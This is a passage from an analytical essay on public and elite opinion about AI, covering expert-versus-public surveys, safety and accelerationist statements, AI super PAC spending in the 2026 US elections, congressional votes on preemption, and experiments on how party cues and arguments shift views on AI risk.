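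The public gave similar answers about all six uses, whereas the students strongly supported some and were wary of others. The students were also much more supportive than the public of government regulation of AI in weapons and predictive policing, though the two groups hardly differed on regulating AI in general. They distinguished between what would benefit them personally and what would benefit society, while the public made no measurable distinction for any use.

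The students' opinions of nuclear power, genetically modified food and other technologies also varied more than the public's. Techno-skeptics liked AI less, so a general outlook on technology played a part, but it did not lead the students to approve of every technology.

Students are only a rough substitute for experts. About 12% worked directly in AI and 64% in other computing jobs, so they resemble the staff who build and use such systems more than the people who direct AI research. They took the survey for course credit in 2021, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. They were younger, richer, more often male and far more often Asian than the public, and any of these differences could contribute to the gaps.

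### Weighing risk against benefit

A German study compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts on 71 scenarios, from AI in healthcare to machines destroying humanity. According to PsyPost, participants rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and beneficial it would be, and how they felt about it overall. On average, the experts thought the scenarios were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

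The researchers also estimated how much risk and benefit each counted toward the overall evaluation. Risk had half the weight of benefit for the public and a third for experts, so the two groups would judge some scenarios differently even if they agreed about what would happen. This is closer to a difference in values than are the disputes about forecasts that Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests.

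Both groups' overall feelings could follow perfectly from their views of risk and benefit, even with a weight of a half in one group and a third in the other, so the difference in weights is not a difference in constraint.

American surveys show a similar gap in optimism. In 2024, Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed more than 5,000 adults and more than 1,000 US-based experts who had published on AI. The experts were far more positive about AI's potential, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that the difference was especially large for medical care, the economy and education. Yet both groups wanted more control over AI and worried that government oversight would be too lax. The students and the public in the Georgia Tech study also agreed about regulation while disagreeing about benefits, so the result is less likely to depend on one set of questions.

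The studies agree less about risk. Bao and colleagues found that scientists and the American public gave almost the same ratings, but the German public saw more risk than the experts, and so did American voters in a study that Hatz and colleagues cite. Those voters considered society-wide risks both more likely and more damaging than AI experts did, although both groups favored regulation. The results may differ because the American public has grown more worried since Bao and colleagues surveyed it in 2020. They may also differ because the studies asked about different risks, some of which, such as power and lost jobs, also worry scientists. On policy, experts' views are sometimes close to the public's. Tech Brew reports that 25% of researchers in the AI industry and 20% of the British public would let companies train models on any publicly available data.

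### Why expertise is not the same as ideology

If a future survey found that experts' answers to identical questions were more closely correlated than the public's, that would not by itself show that experts are more ideological. Someone who knows how AI systems work may connect two opinions because the facts connect them. As with the clusters in Field's survey, such links are not evidence of an outlook that extends beyond AI.

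Bao cites a survey in which government officials and the public answered the same factual questions about controversial political subjects. The officials knew more, but they were about as divided by party as the public.

Expertise can also lower correlations. In a simple model, a person's opinion of each use of AI is the sum of a general attitude to AI and a separate judgment about that use. If general attitudes have a variance of 1 and the separate judgments have a variance of 0.5, opinions of any two uses correlate at 1 / 1.5, or .67. If people then learn more and the variance of their separate judgments rises to, say, 2, the correlation falls to 1 / 3, or .33, and they appear less constrained even though they have thought harder about AI.

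Random guessing with a variance of 2 would produce exactly the same figure in a public with the same spread of general attitudes. A single survey can't distinguish the two groups, but repeated interviews could.

The students' sharper distinctions between uses do not prove that their answers correlated less. If every student rated AI weapons exactly two points below medical AI, the averages would be far apart but the correlation would be perfect. It would be weaker only if the gap differed from student to student. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues show that the students' averages and some effects of values varied more between uses, which makes such differences plausible, but a table of correlations would be better evidence.

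The students' political views also varied less than the public's, with a standard deviation of 0.93 compared with 1.23. If politics affected opinion on AI equally strongly in both groups, a correlation of .30 in the public would shrink to about .23 among the students, because there were fewer conservatives to compare with the liberals. Finding that ideology predicts little among experts is therefore weaker evidence against an ideological elite than it first appears.

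### The closest thing to a direct test

The most relevant evidence on constraint is in the notes to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' article, which report how the four values relate to each other in the two samples. Individualism and egalitarianism support opposite positions on many political questions, so people with well-organized views should tend to hold one and reject the other. This pattern was much clearer among the students than among the public, as Converse would have predicted.

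However, the survey included four attention checks. When the researchers removed the least attentive quarter of all respondents, who came disproportionately from the public, the relationship in the public moved much closer to the students'. Much of the apparent lack of structure came from people who were not reading carefully. Some of them may also pay little attention to politics, which would fit Converse's account, but people can hurry through an online survey during a pandemic and still have opinions.

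Techno-skepticism, however, was more closely tied to risk aversion and individualism among the public than among the students. These differences also became much smaller among attentive respondents.

These studies establish that experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but not that experts' opinions about AI are more constrained. The correlations they report for both groups involve general values, and some suggest more constraint among experts while others suggest less. Researchers could make the missing comparison without a new survey. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked students and the public about the same uses of AI, so researchers with the original data could calculate the correlations among those answers for attentive respondents in each group and correct them for the reliability of each group's answers.

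## What elite camps write, fund and vote for

Surveys reach few of the people with the most power over AI. But those people publish arguments, fund election campaigns and vote on bills, and these acts give some evidence of which opinions go together. They take more commitment than answering a questionnaire, so a $25 million donation is good evidence that the donor cares. Donations and votes are weaker evidence of what people believe, because donors also give to gain access and legislators also vote to be on the winning side.

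### Two short statements from the safety side

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center kept the text short because people found it hard to voice such fears in public. As a result, signing it committed nobody to a view on regulation, the speed of development, China, state power or open models, which anyone can download and modify.

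Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". They included the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck and the former national security officials Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of seven former members of Congress from both parties and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, so people who agreed about the danger did not all support the same policy. Among the public, worry was also only weakly linked to support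 for regulation.

The case for a ban follows from safety advocates' usual premises. If nobody knows how to control such a system and a mistake could be irreversible, nobody should build one yet. Restrictions on the most capable open models follow almost as directly, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Someone who accepts every premise of the argument could still want either a treaty with Beijing or a United States far enough ahead to be cautious. The argument is also hard to reconcile with distrust of government, since a ban would need inspectors with authority over private data centers. Bannon and Beck, who have spent years attacking federal power, signed anyway. They may distrust technology companies even more than they distrust Washington, or they may never have considered enforcement, in which case Converse would not have expected the contradiction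 to trouble them.

### The accelerationist package

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on October 16, 2023. He argued that technology is the main source of growth, that AI will save lives, and that slowing it down therefore kills people. He named "deceleration" as an enemy. He also took positions well beyond AI, attacking central planning and a universal basic income. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) treated the manifesto as a political program.

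Andreessen had covered AI policy in more detail that June in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He described AI as code that people own and control, which is close to the "controllable tool" view that Field found among some AI experts. He wanted open models to spread freely and opposed rules that would protect large AI companies from competitors. He considered Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, and wanted government and industry to work together to prevent it.

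His argument about lost lives depends on numbers he did not supply. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs if

Δp × N > L

where Δp is how much the delay reduces the chance of human extinction, N is the world's population and L is the number of people who die because cures and other benefits arrive late. Suppose L is 1 million. With 8 billion people in the world, delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than 0.0125 percentage points. A safety advocate could accept the formula and still favor delay, because the two sides disagree mainly about Δp. Someone who thinks people will always control AI puts it at about zero.

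Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, reaches the same conclusion from a different premise. Its founders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that the universe favors systems that capture and use more energy, and that civilization should follow this tendency. They said they had no particular attachment to biological life. An obvious objection is that people have no reason to welcome a tendency just because it is physical. Andreessen listed Verdon's pseudonym among his "patron saints", although his own argument is that machines serve people. The two men would give similar answers to a survey question about how fast to develop AI, but Verdon cares much less whether humans remain in charge.

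Andreessen's other positions are only loosely connected to developing AI quickly. A few closed companies with huge budgets might develop it faster than many small ones, so speed does not require open models. Open models also make it harder to stay ahead of China, because Chinese developers can download them. And a national effort to beat China gives the government a larger role than one would expect an opponent of central planning to support. These positions fit together better as the views of a start-up investor, since start-ups often build on open models and can't easily afford to comply with complicated rules.

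### The third position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out an alternative to both camps in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI with electricity and the internet and objected to treating it as a separate species. In November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative but expect its effects to be limited by how fast people and organizations change. They want to reform existing institutions and build many kinds of defense against AI's risks, above all resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover.

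Their chart has one axis for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and another for how seriously they take the obstacles. One corner represents the belief that superintelligence will remove the obstacles. They say the two louder camps share this belief, with many AI company heads celebrating the result and many safety advocates dreading it. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly criticizes both the panic over rogue machines and the utopian promises.

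| Subject | Safety statements | Andreessen | Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees | As fast as possible | Institutions will limit the pace of change |
| Regulation | Ban one kind of system | Little, and none that protects large companies | Reform institutions and use many defenses |
| Open models | No position | Let them spread freely | Against keeping AI in few hands (2025 essay) |
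| China | No position | The United States must win | No position among their main theses |
| State power | No position, though a ban needs enforcement | Against planning, for a joint effort to beat China | Work through reformed institutions |

If obstacles slow AI's effects, society has time to adapt and less need for an emergency ban. A few months' lead over China would also matter less, because the benefits would depend on how well a country uses AI. But the whole position depends on those obstacles, which would shrink if AI became able to reorganize companies and agencies by itself. Kapoor and colleagues list self-improving AI among the subjects that need better evidence.

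In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They added that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. Both difficulties are to be expected when belief systems have a strong central premise. Even if someone averages the two forecasts, it is hard to prepare halfway for a world in which institutions set the pace of change.

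All these texts come from people who write about AI for a living or feel strongly enough to sign a statement. Andreessen's set of positions covers the most subjects, while the safety statements attracted a broad coalition largely because they left most subjects out. Each signature records agreement with only one statement, so even 65,000 of them provide no information about constraint, meaning how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. Researchers could learn more by checking who signed several different statements and who signed only one.

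### Where the money went

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI spending in the 2026 US elections. A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns but can't give to candidates directly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

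Despite their rivalry, the two networks both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). They mainly disagree over preemption, which means replacing state laws with a federal standard. But even Public First's leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed comprehensive rules.

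The total that donors have given is uncertain. Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By about July, its three super PACs had raised $75.8 million, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Part of the difference may be pledges, or money in a nonprofit arm that does not have to name its donors. Spending is easier to follow because super PACs have to report it. The table gives the tracker's figures for the same period.

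| Spending by about July 2026 | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| Supporting Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
| Opposing Democrats | $8.0 million | $0 |
| Opposing Republicans | $0 | $0.1 million |

A network's position on AI regulation was a poor guide to which party it helped. Public First, the safety network, spent more supporting Democrats than Republicans, but only because of one candidate. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on his candidacy at $21.3 million. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million of that against him, which leaves roughly $13.2 million from Public First in his favor. Outside this race, Public First had spent about $2.4 million supporting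 Democrats and $4.7 million supporting Republicans. Leading the Future's support was more evenly divided, with $7.2 million for Democrats and $9.3 million for Republicans.

The final totals show the same effect. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). These totals count spending against a candidate in a Democratic primary as help for the other Democrats. Without the $21.3 million spent for and against Bores, the Democratic figure is $28.9 million, almost the same as the Republican one. Another tracker put total spending at $72.3 million, including nearly $28 million from groups that want fewer rules (Gil, 2026, *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly*).

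The even split is weaker evidence about the donors' own politics. Both networks have one arm for each party because a group that wants something from Congress needs allies in both parties. A donor who cared only about AI would support this arrangement, and a committed partisan might too, for practical reasons. The donors' personal gifts to candidates would better measure their ideology.

### What the results show

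The networks mostly chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. CNBC reports that by the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost. Neither network backed an underdog, according to White. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A high success rate therefore reflects how the networks picked candidates more than what their money achieved.

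| Race | Network's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future, $8.1 million against Bores; Public First, about $15 million for him by Stan's count | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Buckhout lost in November |
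| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican), in his primary | Ricketts won in November |

Most of the amounts outside New York and South Carolina come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. She also lists four losing Republican Senate candidates backed by Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group. But Democrats won control of both chambers, and most Republicans in close races who had help from either AI network lost. Anger at the president's party could explain nearly all of these results. The Bores primary doesn't clearly show what voters thought about AI either, because the winner, Micah Lasher,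 had also campaigned on AI safety.

Data centers, the large buildings that house AI computers, were more obviously an issue for voters. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election night. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and linked the buildings to the cost of living. Converse expected ordinary people to have real opinions about familiar subjects like these, and neither network had been founded to argue about them.

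### Votes in Congress

The best-known congressional vote on AI is a poor measure of senators' views. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had championed it but voted to remove it once it was clear that he had lost. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Cruz, then abandoned that deal and led the effort to strike the provision with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

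Only one senator dissented in a Senate of 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats and independents, so the correlation between vote and party could not have exceeded about .1. The count shows that Republican leaders could not keep their own party united on preemption. It doesn't show which senators believe in state regulation and which did not want to be on the losing side.

They tried again that autumn, when House leaders sought unsuccessfully to add preemption to the annual defense bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's commission on AI, described bipartisan opposition to "preempting with nothing". He noted that many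 Democrats had recently backed a federal standard for children's online safety that let states go further. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what would replace the state laws, which a yes-or-no question about preemption would not measure.

*Newsweek* rated every sitting legislator from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) based on votes and public statements. In its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If ratings within each party had a standard deviation of 1, that gap would imply a correlation of about .64 between party and rating.

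This result is hard to reconcile with the wide party gap in the NOTUS database. The difference may be partly because NOTUS usually counted support for safeguards as criticism and left out members who had said little. Newsweek included everyone, and if it gave middling scores to members without a clear record, the party averages would have moved closer together. The two results are compatible if party strongly predicts how legislators talk about AI in general and what they think of data centers, but only weakly predicts their views on safety. Data centers raise older disputes about energy, local control and corporate tax breaks, so the strongest party division over AI is probably not about its dangers.

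Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats were boosters. This doesn't show whether supporting AI contributed to their defeats, because boosters may have been just as common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

Bills are better evidence of what their sponsors want than of what Congress would pass. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making developers submit advanced AI to government evaluation before release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three newer proposals. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one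 Republican backer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force. Democrats have taken the lead, but three proposals are too few to show that the parties have divided over catastrophic risk.

### Divisions inside the parties

Among Republicans, the widest division is between populists and the administration's allies in the technology industry. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the 2025 moratorium, as did Bannon. The investor David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, supported overriding state laws. Florida became a center of the dispute because its governor, Ron DeSantis, wanted the state to regulate AI despite Trump's objections. Leading the Future helped fund a committee supporting Byron Donalds, Trump's choice to succeed DeSantis, according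 to the public radio station WYSU (2026).

Both factions call themselves conservative and can derive their positions from conservative principles. Populists appeal to states' rights, the protection of families and suspicion of large companies, while the technology allies appeal to free markets and national strength. Left-right ideology alone does not settle which of these principles should decide AI policy, so it only weakly constrains conservatives' views on the issue. Trump's voters are also divided between safety and speed.

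Democrats are divided too, though more quietly. Before signing the RAISE Act, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then supported the law while spending millions against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to take advanced AI seriously and has ceded the debate to the right. If so, left-wing elites have given their supporters few party cues about catastrophic risk. Their cues about data centers have been much clearer. Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on ads opposing the centers, by Newsweek's count.

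### Changing sides in autumn 2026

Several people moved away from their camp's expected position in the autumn of 2026. In September the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. Sinha notes that an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly that month and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trump argued at the United Nations for renaming AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever won it would win everything. A week later, on September 29, he and several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

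In November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report was based on employees' conversations with journalists, so the share who feel this way is unknown.

These events are a rough test of dynamic constraint. If opinions about AI were tightly linked, a company head who came to favor a slowdown should also have become more supportive of binding rules and less worried about losing to China. Public statements do not show that this happened. Trump accepted safety commitments without giving up the race. Voluntary promises were perhaps the one policy that an accelerationist president and nervous companies could both accept, because neither side had to change its mind about anything else.

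### Interest or ideology

Financial interest is a simpler explanation for these positions. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, and strict rules could reduce the value of those investments. The encyclopedia article on his manifesto cites a *New York Times* report that a proposed tax on billionaires helped turn him toward Trump. According to the Brennan Center, Google gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration while asking for permission to train AI on copyrighted material. Citation Needed notes that critics of Anthropic suspect the rules it favors would help its business. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay from the start of the debate, warned legislators to look for commercial and national security motives behind each faction's language.

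Commercial interest probably explains a good deal about who pays, but less about which side they take. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet OpenAI's president helps fund one network and Anthropic's chief executive helps fund the other. Perhaps Anthropic has already paid for safety work and would gain if its rivals had to do the same. But if both opposing and supporting regulation show self-interest, the explanation fits any position a company could take.

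A better test is whether people act against their own financial interest. Carson told CNBC that Public First had received donations from employees of OpenAI, Google and X, companies that might prefer fewer rules. He has a reason to say so, and his group does not publish its donors. Hinton and Bannon had no AI company to protect when they signed the superintelligence statement. The 2017 survey of technology founders suggested that at least some of the founders' support for markets was sincere.

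Interest and ideology overlap, because Converse counted shared interests among the social sources of constraint, but ideology predicts a wider set of connected positions. An investor protecting a portfolio should have firm views on preemption, liability and copyright, but no particular reason to connect them with basic income or population growth. Leading the Future has a narrow program, as one would expect from commercial interest. Andreessen, who helped fund it, also wrote a much broader manifesto, much of which would do nothing for his investments. He may well hold a sincere ideology and spend money on the part of it that affects his business.

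A few rich people also make the conflict look larger. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $50 million between them, more than the roughly $44 million that both networks had spent by the end of June. Most AI researchers are far from either extreme, and very few name existential risk as their main worry, but a donor who can pay for every advertisement on both sides has more influence than thousands of moderate researchers. Measures based on money also miss groups that spend nothing on elections. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, used their November essay to launch a research organization, and a count of campaign spending would leave out their position.

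## Experiments and repeat interviews on what changes opinions

Politicians, donors and company heads now send the public conflicting messages about AI. These messages could eventually divide public opinion along party lines, which mostly hasn't happened yet, but only if people hear and believe them. The political scientist John Zaller explained how people take up such messages in his influential book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992).

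### How a dispute among elites reaches the public

Zaller's model has three steps:

1. People receive messages from politicians, experts and journalists. Those who follow politics closely receive many more than those who don't.
2. People accept or reject each message. They reject it if they can tell that it conflicts with their values or loyalties, which takes some political knowledge. Inattentive people accept most of the few messages they receive, even contradictory ones. Each accepted message becomes a "consideration", or a reason to favor or oppose something.
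3. When an interviewer asks a question, people sample the considerations that come to mind, especially recent ones, and answer with a rough average.

The table uses invented numbers for a dispute in which the leaders of two parties send the same number of messages. Everyone accepts 80% of the messages they hear from their own party, but attentive people are much better at spotting and rejecting messages from the other party.

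| Attention to politics | Hears a given message | Accepts it if from the other party | Hears and accepts: own party | Hears and accepts: other party | Own party's share of considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 70% | 16% | 14% | 53% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 67% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 72% | 9% | 89% |

If people answer from whichever consideration comes to mind first, the gap between the parties is 7 points among the least attentive and 78 points among the most attentive. Moderately attentive people absorb the most from the other side, because they hear a fair amount of its message but don't reliably reject it. If leaders of both parties had sent the same message, 72% of attentive people and 16% of inattentive people would have absorbed it, with no gap between the parties.

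AI does not yet fit either case. Both parties are divided over AI, so an attentive Republican hears contradictory messages from politicians she trusts. Zaller's model therefore predicts little partisan sorting on AI risk for now, even among attentive people.

### Experiments that name a party

To test directly whether party endorsements change opinions, researchers would tell randomly chosen people that a party or its leader supports an AI safety rule, then compare their answers with those of people who weren't told this. Few researchers have done this. Studies more often vary the content of a policy, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did in seven countries in December 2025.

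In summer 2024, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke recruited 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents online for an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). Some read about Democratic candidates using AI to deceive voters, some read the same about Republican candidates, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Among people who had read nothing, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats agreed that it should. Reading about deception made Democrats significantly more supportive of a halt, whichever party's candidates they read about.

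Party loyalty therefore does not seem to have determined how Democrats reacted. But the text was not a party cue in the usual sense, because it identified which party had misbehaved without stating what either party wanted to do about AI.

In the other experiment, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Donald Trump had appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully name either president. People were more willing to hand the decision to AI when told that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. The researchers estimate that support rose by over 45% among people for whom the information changed their view of Powell's party. This effect is large, but it concerns whom people trust with a decision, not how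 dangerous they think AI is.

Opinions about AI seem to depend partly on who is in power. In a daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republicans became more supportive of AI development than Democrats in December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and both chambers of Congress, but before Trump took office. In the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, when Biden was president, Republicans were keener than Democrats to halt AI. By September 2026, Harris voters were keener than Trump voters on a pause. LSE (2019) describes a similar pattern with the federal budget deficit, which worried Democrats more under George W. Bush and Republicans more under Barack Obama.

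Research on other subjects suggests that explicit party cues could strongly influence opinion on AI. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) tested cues from Trump and Biden on 24 issues. The cues often moved the two leaders' supporters more than arguments did, but they did not make people less receptive to arguments for the other side. *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues* found that cues matter less than policy details when people can easily tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative. Few people could tell this about a rule on testing AI models, so most might rely heavily on their party's position.

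Without a comparison group, a poll that mentions a leader can't measure how much the mention changes people's answers. In Demand Progress' *Preemption polling toplines final* (2025), Democrats read that Trump and some Republicans were behind a bill to block state AI laws, and 71% wanted their own leaders to oppose it. Many would probably have opposed the bill without being told who was behind it.

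### Arguments without a party label

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested political arguments about AI and automation by surveying 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read one of three invented political statements about the economic effects, while a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene.

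| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share mentioning job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

People who started out optimistic responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists more to the optimistic one, so opinions moved closer together. This fits Zaller's model, since nothing in the statements showed that they came from the other side. A party label might have made some readers reject them.

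All three statements slightly increased support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education. Even the optimistic statement did so, although it made people less likely to want any intervention. If people's opinions had strong dynamic constraint, their general view and their views on specific policies should have moved in the same direction.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, also found that a message's content affected opinion. Among 2,142 Americans, a positive message about AI's effect on the environment reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, though neither source was a party leader. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI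 Regulation*, designed an experiment varying both the message and its source. Repeating that design with party leaders as the sources would show how much of an effect comes from the argument and how much from party loyalty.

### What happened with climate change

Because there is so little direct evidence on AI, climate change is the best-documented comparison. It did not start as a clear party issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect in his 1988 presidential campaign. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. Yet the parties in Congress had been moving apart on environmental votes since the early 1990s. So a lopsided vote like the Senate's 99 to 1 on state AI laws does not guarantee lasting agreement.

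The public divided over global warming later. In 1997, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that its effects had already begun. Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser (2000) examined an early step in this split, the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty that autumn. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved apart. By 2008, roughly three quarters of Democrats and two fifths of Republicans told Gallup that the effects had begun. By 2023, ideology explained 31% of the variance in Americans' ratings of climate scientists.

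Politicians divided before most of their supporters did, which supports Zaller's account but doesn't prove that politicians caused the division, since industry campaigns and partisan media were also active. Supporters can also divide when one party's cues are clearer than the other's. Merkley and Stecula (2021) found that messages from Democratic politicians tended to come before increases in Republican skepticism, as if Republicans were reacting against the other party more than following their own. If so, a Democratic campaign for AI safety could make Republicans less worried about AI even if Republican leaders said little.

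### An evening at Harvard

Opinions can also change because people hear an argument for the first time. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed attendees of a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

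Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
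| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The average estimate across the whole sample rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The 60% in the top row represents only nine people, and the true share among similar newcomers could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Only two self-described experts changed their views, so the study is not good evidence that experts generally become less worried. The overall pattern, a correlation of −.38 between earlier exposure and change, is better supported. Field's small reading experiment on AI experts also found little change.

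The audience does not represent the public well. They chose to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. In Zaller's terms, they were unusually likely both to receive the message and to accept it. Half the attendees are also missing from the matched sample, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

The study also had no control group. People who answer the same question twice in an evening may change their answer because they have thought about it more, or because they can guess what the speaker hopes to hear. Attendees reported their earlier exposure only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed their sense of how much they had known. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. An experiment could address most of these problems by inviting people at random to this talk, a skeptic's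 talk or an unrelated one, and asking them again a month later.

### Non-attitudes or learning

It is tempting to conclude that the newcomers had non-attitudes, since an hour was enough to move most of them. But a reasonable person should also change her mind most when the arguments are new to her. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the danger is real / chance of it if the danger is not real)

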